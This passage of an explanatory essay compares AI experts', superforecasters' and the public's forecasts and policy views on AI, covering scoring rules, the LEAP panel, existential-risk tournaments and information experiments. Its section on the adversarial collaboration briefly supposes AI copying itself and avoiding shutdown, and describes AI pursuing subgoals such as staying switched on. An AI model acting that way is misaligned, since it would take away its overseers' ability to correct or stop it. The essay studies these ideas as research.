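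Brauner and colleagues found a similar separation in the German public, where people who thought the AI scenarios more likely were no more positive about them overall. Experts who thought the scenarios more likely tended to be more positive. Persuading the public that AI will soon do more might therefore not make people like it any better, unless they also came to expect more benefit from it.

Anthropic's staff are also an imperfect stand-in for AI experts. The survey covered every department, so it presumably included people such as recruiters and accountants, who may have no expertise in AI. Their financial interest in AI may also make staff too ready to believe that it will become very capable, although that wouldn't by itself make their forecasts wrong. To judge how much the financial interest matters, we would need to compare their forecasts with those of people who know AI well but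 have less to gain from it.

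## Probability forecasts from experts, forecasters and the public

To find out whether people disagree about what AI will do, researchers need to ask them about the same event and get comparable answers. Answers such as "very concerned" don't allow this comparison, and neither do most public debates. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that participants in debates such as congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the estimates they start from.

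Belief elicitation means asking people for their beliefs in a form that researchers can compare and later score, usually as probabilities. Ideally it measures the $p$'s in the model of support and not the $v$'s.

### Why honesty pays

A good forecasting question describes an event so precisely that people with opposite views of AI would later agree on whether it had happened. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each person's probability into a penalty. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for weather forecasts:

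$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which only one had a solution at the time. The median expert said 60%. Someone who really believes 60% can't improve the score she expects by saying anything else:

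| Probability she reports | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

In general, if she believes $q$ and reports $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Her report affects only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when she reports what she believes. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$, she would do best by claiming to be certain. Her expected penalty would then be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for reporting her belief.

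OpenAI settled the question about mathematics early, in September 2026, by publishing a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The median expert therefore scores 0.16. The most confident quarter, who had said more than 81%, score below 0.04, and the least confident quarter, who had said less than 30%, score above 0.49. A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, since a reckless forecaster will sometimes be right, so researchers average scores over many questions.

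### Questions that go wrong

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording.

Some survey answers may express a mood rather than a forecast. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI would lead to various developments. About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans. These answers could be consistent, because a superintelligent machine might still do some manual jobs worse than humans, but it seems more likely that some people agreed with whatever matched their level of worry.

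A probability can also hide how little a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side, with up to three more stars on sides you know nothing about. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Someone who answers 40% gives a number near the middle of that range without showing how much they don't know. CSET considers this lack of knowledge the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk.

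The first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the survey that included the Millennium Prize question, contained a less obvious error. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance of being closest to reality. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

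The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the percentage is then

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

This holds because LEAP scores the question by squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

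The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the report. It defended the question, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored but would also ask directly how likely rapid progress is. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that there was no slower option to choose.

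### The same questions for three groups

The error affected one of 18 questions, and LEAP is still the most careful comparison of what experts and the public expect from AI. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. It also surveys about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

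In 2025 the experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. Both FrontierMath forecasts now look too low, though the experts were closer. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on an even harder section of the benchmark.

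Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap, because members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more progress than those who had forecast badly. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance.

The institute asked about AI's longer-term effects in April and May 2026, and published the results as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

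| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 58% | 70% | 42% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 73% | 70% | 49% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% | 51% | 67% |

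The superforecasters were the most hopeful group overall, although most of them presumably don't work in AI. This is some evidence that optimism about AI doesn't depend on working in the field. The experts were about as gloomy as the public about relationships, but more of them expected AI to do good overall. They may expect larger benefits elsewhere or give relationships less weight, but we can't tell which from the survey.

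The experts' 58% is close to the 56% that Pew found in 2024, but the public's 42% is far above Pew's 17%. The two surveys worded the question differently, and LEAP's public sample is mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. LEAP weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting by age or education can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting. LEAP may therefore understate the gap between experts and the public.

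The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between the public and the experts widened slightly over nine months of the same AI news. Perhaps the public followed the news less closely, or did not believe it.

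### How much experts disagree with each other

The median expert forecast summarizes a wide range of views. A quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

For many questions, LEAP also asked each person for a range. The median expert, for instance, saw a 75% chance that AI would assist with at least 9% of working hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues could then compare how unsure experts were individually with how much they disagreed. The total spread of forecasts, measured as variance, has two parts:

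$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is expert $i$'s average forecast and $\sigma_i$ is the typical distance the expert expects between that forecast and the outcome. If two experts forecast 10% and 30%, and each expects to be off by about 10 points, the uncertainty and disagreement parts are both 100, so the split is even. In the real forecasts, 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

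Experts' forecasts differ, which is a problem for the view that the public lacks information, because it is unclear which forecast a better-informed public would adopt. Someone who expects AI to discover few new drugs is far from the median expert's forecast but may agree exactly with a professor of machine learning.

### Company leaders and everyone else

LEAP partly tests whether a financial interest in AI makes people expect more of it. Murphy and colleagues found that industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists made similar forecasts; the differences were small and rarely statistically significant. However, only about a quarter of the industry group, roughly 20 people, worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to reveal much about forecasts at those companies.

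Leaders of AI companies and Anthropic's staff have much higher expectations of AI than the public. The leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

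Some of this gap may come from different definitions of AGI. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and running it costs at most five times as much as employing a human. A company leader could announce AGI years before a system met that standard. But experts outside the companies have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could do software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

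### Similar forecasts, different policies

If beliefs explained the whole gap between experts and the public, the two groups should want similar policies wherever their forecasts match. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults and found that their forecasts matched on whether AI systems would ever have subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive or feel things such as pleasure or pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

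The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, compared with 30% and 60% for the public. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in the date by which the two groups gave it a 50% chance, though the public gave a higher chance that it would never happen.

These figures also depend on how the question was asked. Other respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, which is hard to reconcile with 60% by 2100. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", which probably made them seem more certain than they were that AI would have subjective experience. In both formats, experts and the public gave similar answers, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the dates.

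On policy, the groups were far apart:

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% |
| Disagree with a government ban | 66% | 41% |
| Agree that governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |

Different values would explain this, but so might different beliefs about risk. More of the public (59%) than of the researchers (46%) thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. Researchers also have a stake, because a ban might stop some of their work. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether people want rules to protect humans, to protect the AI systems, or simply as a precaution.

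Researchers and the public gave similar answers to one question that comes closer to values. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% for researchers and 67% for the public, so in terms of inductive risk, the two groups set almost the same standard of evidence.

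### Four months of argument

Experts who share most of the relevant information can still disagree about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether they would converge if they explained their reasons to each other. Between June and October 2022, 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and debated them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, superforecasters put it at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

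Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about distant events, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

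The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, which would put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament's participants. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

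Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such questions about AI, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

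The forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions didn't agree with each other about the long term. Accuracy on those questions had practically no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### Understanding without agreeing

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not read background material, debated online and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried participants were experts, many with links to the effective altruism movement. Most of the others were superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

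| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Unworried participants | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well. Lack of effort by the unworried side doesn't seem to explain it either, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried side. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

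Both the worried and the unworried group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the unworried group's was 2450. The unworried group assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones. The two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years.

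The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the results are weak evidence of how often experts in general change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a more ordinary group of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

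Experts who were more familiar with AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are unworried because they haven't read the research. This applies the deficit model to experts, and it has the same selection problem, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

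Field also gave each expert one of four texts at random. Two were warnings about advanced AI, one was an older essay on dangerous technologies in general, and one was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people were left by that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of whether studying the subject would change someone's mind.

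### Why disagreement can outlast information

The participants in the collaboration were estimating how likely a catastrophe was, and two people who agree on how terrible it would be can still give different estimates. Disagreement that remains after people share their evidence therefore does not show that they want different things.

Different starting probabilities are enough to keep the two sides in disagreement. Suppose both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the rule used earlier for the engineer's reassurance, each side should double its odds. The worried side goes from 25% to 40%, and the unworried side from 0.1% to 0.2%. The gap between them grows from about 25 to about 40 percentage points, even though both responded correctly to the same evidence. To bring the unworried side up to 25%, the evidence would have to be over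 300 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

Values may still have influenced each side's starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both sides would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that loyalty or trust mattered as well as argument. But loyalty and trust also matter in many disputes that have nothing to do with values, and following well-informed colleagues is often sensible.

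*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by analyzing what prominent AI optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorted their arguments into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals, and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions. However, it covers only the reasons people gave in public. Someone who dislikes the idea of a world run by machines may instead predict that it would be dangerous, because a prediction is more likely to persuade people who don't share the dislike.

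## What happens when people are given information

People who think AI is risky also tend to want stricter rules for it, but that doesn't show that their beliefs cause their policy views. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Most groups preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, and people who saw AI as risky preferred them more strongly. They varied the proposals at random, but could not vary how risky people thought AI was. Someone who simply dislikes AI may both call it risky and want to slow it down.

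An information-provision experiment avoids this problem by changing the belief. Researchers give facts or forecasts to a random part of their sample and compare the answers with everyone else's. If the public mainly lacks information, people who receive it should change their expectations and then their policy views.

### How the experiment works

Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review how economists run these studies. The full design has four steps:

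1. Ask everyone for a belief, such as the chance that the benefits system will wrongly refuse a claimant.
2. Give a random half of them some information, such as the result of an audit.
3. Ask everyone for the belief again.
4. Ask everyone which policy they support.

Asking people to estimate a risk before they are given information shows who has something to learn. If some people overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, accurate information will move their estimates in opposite directions, and the average may not change. It helps to ask for a number instead of a word such as "high".

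The third step shows whether the information got through. Economists call its effect on the belief the first stage. One way to express it is as a learning rate, the share of the distance to the new information that a person travels:

$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{\text{new belief} - \text{old belief}}{\text{information} - \text{old belief}}$$

If Ruth starts at 60%, hears that the audit found 10% and moves to 45%, her learning rate is 0.3, because she moved 15 points across a 50-point gap. People sometimes change an answer because they have had longer to think, so researchers subtract any similar change among people who weren't given the information. Haaland and colleagues list learning rates of 0.39 for people shown a professional forecast of inflation and 0.32 for those shown one of recession risk. Even on these fairly dry subjects, people moved less than halfway towards the professionals'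 forecasts.

### From a belief gap to a policy gap

The last step makes it possible to estimate how much a belief matters for policy. Let $\bar S$ be a group's average support for a policy and $\bar p$ its average belief. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\bar S_{\text{told}} - \bar S_{\text{not told}}}{\bar p_{\text{told}} - \bar p_{\text{not told}}}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the change in support for each point of change in belief. Here is an invented example, with 3,000 members of the public in each group:

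| | Public, not told | Public, told | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of a wrongful refusal | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Support letting AI decide claims | 30% | 34% | 62% |

Hearing about the audit lowered the public's estimate by 10 points and raised support by 4, or 0.4 points of support for each point the estimate fell. The experts' estimate is 30 points lower than that of members of the public who heard nothing. If the public's estimate fell to the experts' level, support should rise by 30 × 0.4 = 12 points. The difference in estimates would therefore explain 12 of the 32 points between the two groups on policy. The other 20 could come from values, stakes or other beliefs, such as how much faster the system would be.

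This is better evidence than the decomposition of Brauner and colleagues' data, because the researchers caused the change in belief. But the calculation assumes that each of the next 20 points of belief would matter as much as each of the first 10, and that people who ignored the audit would react like those who accepted it. It also assumes that the audit affected support only through this one estimate. Haaland and colleagues warn that people often update several beliefs at once. In one study, information about inflation also changed what people expected of economic growth. An audit might likewise convince people that the benefits agency is honest, and some of the 4 points would then be due to that belief.

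The sample also has to be large. With 3,000 people in each group, the true rise in support could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the belief gap might explain between 5 and 19 of the 32 points. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, but with only 700, the estimate of how much the belief gap explains would range from slightly below zero to 27 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

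### Telling people when AI will take jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 US adults responded to forecasts about AI and work. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, while a fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and policy views.

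In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), giving people forecasts about automation hardly changed when they expected it to happen, according to the abstract. Together, the forecasts slightly raised concern about technology causing unemployment, but they did not affect support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

New forecasts didn't change people's policy views, but they barely changed people's expectations either, so the result doesn't show that policy views come from values. Suppose that expecting automation ten years sooner would make people 10 percentage points more likely to support a basic income. A forecast that moved their expected date by only six months should then raise support by half a point. In a sample of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of four points on a yes-or-no question, so Menon and Zhang could not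 have distinguished this effect from no effect.

The experiment is more informative about persuasion. If people just hadn't heard what experts predict, hearing it should have changed their estimates. It didn't, and distrust may be part of the reason. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing a job, and Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was two years away. Haaland and colleagues likewise note that people can dismiss information that is too far from what they believe. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so some may have accepted them and thought their own jobs were an exception.

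Earlier forecast dates, such as 2026, did not worry people more than later ones, so the small rise in worry may not have been a response to the forecasts either. It seems more likely that reading about machines replacing workers reminded people of a worry they already had.

### When beliefs move and policy views don't

Zhang ran three experiments on automation before the current generation of AI. In those, too, raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers (*No Rage Against Machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019). An important difference is that the information in Zhang's experiments did change people's factual beliefs about the risk, according to *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024).

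In research on other subjects, information often changes people's beliefs with little effect on their policy preferences. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which accurate figures on American incomes made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. In other cases, policy views move almost as much as beliefs. In an experiment on immigration, people who read research showing that low-skilled immigrants do not harm the job market became more optimistic about immigration's effects on jobs by 17% of a standard deviation, and more favourable to low-skilled immigration by 14%.

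When people's beliefs change but their policy views don't, the reason may be their values, but it may also be a second belief. Suppose a woman thinks retraining helps only one displaced worker in ten, and a forecast raises the number of jobs she expects AI to destroy from 20 in every 100 to 40. She will then think retraining helps four workers instead of two. If she had thought it helped eight in ten, the same forecast would have raised the number from 16 to 32. Her lack of enthusiasm for retraining would therefore be weak evidence of how much she cares about the unemployed. The people in Sapienza and Zingales's survey who doubted that the government would return a petrol tax to them were in a similar position.

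Researchers can also miss an effect of information if they ask about only one policy. Haslberger and colleagues describe research in Spain by Aina Gallego and others, in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

### Passing on what researchers think

Some messages do change what people expect from technology. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment. Showing a random part of the sample scientific findings about the likely effects on the labour market reduced concern, though responses depended on prior beliefs. This is fairly good evidence for the missing-information view, since fear of job losses is a large part of the gap between AI experts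 and the public. However, it is evidence about labour economics more than AI, and Arntz and colleagues first reported it in July 2022, before ChatGPT.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which other researchers told people what scientists agree on about AI. The experiments drew on the "gateway belief" model, in which people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept the scientists' view. The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. Those who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs about AI, felt more hopeful, and were more supportive of AI research.

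That result is weaker than it may sound. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, but not who felt hopeful, so the later causal relationships could run in other directions. Socially beneficial AI is also easy to support, and the public mostly objects to other uses.

A statement about what experts think can also change how people see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, designed to test whether hearing about the scientific consensus on climate change affects people's beliefs partly by changing how credible climate scientists seem. If hearing about a consensus among AI experts makes them seem more credible, distrust need not be a fixed barrier to information. But such statements can also move opinion away from experts, as happened when Sapienza and Zingales told people that economists agreed about stock prices.

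Experts also lack a consensus on many questions about AI, as the LEAP forecasts showed. What people learn may therefore depend on which expert they hear.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 illustrates this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. They had asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded:

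| How much people had heard about the subject | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if they were learning arguments that others already knew. Field's reading experiment, which produced no clear change among AI experts, fits this pattern. But the event moved the audience further from the typical AI researcher. The audience's average estimate rose from about 50% to 57%, while researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%.

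The poll had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on a different subject, or with a more sceptical speaker. People had chosen to attend, and some may have felt they should report a higher figure after hearing Soares, who also co-wrote the study. Only ten respondents called themselves experts, and just two of them changed their answers. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can affect newcomers more than a paragraph does, but weak evidence of how much.

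### What politicians could say about AI

The largest of these experiments tested political messages. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They first asked factual questions and paid people for correct answers. Among those who later read no political message, only about 12% came within five of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Asked whether systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, by following fixed rules or by copying how the human brain works, only 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so many people must have held a mistaken idea rather than no idea.

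Two-thirds (66%) of the same group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. To see whether politicians could change such views, Battiston and colleagues had the rest of the sample read a made-up politician's statement. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The effects, in percentage points, were:

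| Share who ... | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| mention job losses in their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| give pro-market reasons | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear effect |
| are willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

Opinions on AI can therefore change in a few minutes, although not by much. Some people may not have read the text closely. The effects were roughly twice as large among those who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about it, though careful readers may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to persuade.

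The statements mostly changed the views of people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the warnings about jobs mainly affected optimists. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, information made people with different values disagree more. People who knew little about AI weren't noticeably more responsive to the statements, which is some evidence against the missing-information view.

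But each political statement combined a prediction about the economy with a promise of matching policies, such as support for innovation or protection for workers. A reader who then asks for intervention may have come to expect more job losses, or may just have liked the politician's proposal. Battiston and colleagues asked about AI's effect on jobs in general before people read the statements. Afterwards they asked only about people's own jobs, and found no clear difference between the groups. They therefore didn't measure how much the statements changed beliefs about jobs in general, which is the first stage needed to calculate the ratio.

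All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, which included higher unemployment benefits. This suggests that something besides changed forecasts affected people's answers, since expecting AI to create jobs seems an unlikely reason to want higher benefits. It is more likely that reading about AI and the economy made people think about workers who might need help.

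Battiston and colleagues also compared what people said with what they did by offering a choice of three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only around 3% did, and just over half of those signatures went to the balanced petition. The balanced statement had made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign any petition, so a message can raise support for a policy without making people more willing to act on it.

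### Using AI and watching it work

People may learn things from direct experience that they can't learn from a text. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, most of whom rarely or never used it. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

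People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. This result is probably the strongest experimental support for the idea that experts are more hopeful partly because they know AI better. As a rough comparison, Pew found a 52-point gap between experts and the public on whether AI would benefit them personally. The questions and countries differ, but a shift of 5 to 8 points from a survey lasting about half an hour is not trivial.

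It is less clear what people learned. Getting help with an email shows people that ChatGPT can improve emails, but gives them hardly any evidence about whether humanity will survive AI. Some participants may have come away feeling warmer about AI and let that feeling guide all their answers, as the affect heuristic predicts. The tasks were also ones that ChatGPT does well, and half an hour with a chatbot that wrongly refused a benefit claim might have had the opposite effect.

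Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs, but it did make them more supportive of government training and moved them further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about others. If so, concern for other people changed their policy views. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* cautions that AI was still new to most workplaces in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk themselves as companies use it more.

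To make that personal risk vivid, Massimo Anelli and three colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary of the unpublished study, the videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Gallego, who also worked on this study, had found the same pattern in Spain. Information about AI may therefore affect whether people want to restrain the technology more than whether they want to compensate those who lose from it.

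### What else a message can change

People in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is a serious worry about the Harvard poll, and a smaller one about Battiston and colleagues' survey, because 84% of respondents did not think it was politically oriented. It is a poor explanation for Menon and Zhang's results, because participants reported almost no change, and people who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have reported more. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking the same people again a few weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey.

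When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared. Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have given people other things to think about. In the study of recession forecasts, the effect on beliefs also faded, with the learning rate falling from 0.32 to 0.13 within two weeks. The effects of an expert's training presumably last longer, which is another reason not to equate training with a short message.

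The harder problem is that information changes what people attend to as well as what they believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least. A parent moved by the warning about children may already have known that AI could harm children but not been thinking about it when the survey began.

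One solution is to give both groups information on the same subject but with different numbers. AI is well suited to this because experts disagree so much that researchers could show people very different forecasts without deceiving them. For example, they could give half their sample a high forecast from the LEAP survey for drugs discovered with AI, and give the other half a low one. Both groups would be thinking about AI and medicine, so any difference in their policy views would be easier to attribute to the forecast.

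Researchers can also state the probability in a scenario, so that they don't have to persuade anyone of it. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes a survey experiment in which 3,049 Americans and Canadians read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the stated chance that this would be good for the company's workforce overall. Giving the same scenarios to AI experts would show how much of the gap between experts and the public remains when both groups are given the same odds.

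## What happens when people deliberate

In most information experiments, people read a few paragraphs and then give their opinion. They can't ask an expert to clarify, or hear from someone whose benefits an AI system would decide. A deliberative poll lets a sample of the public do both. The American political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

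### How a deliberative poll works

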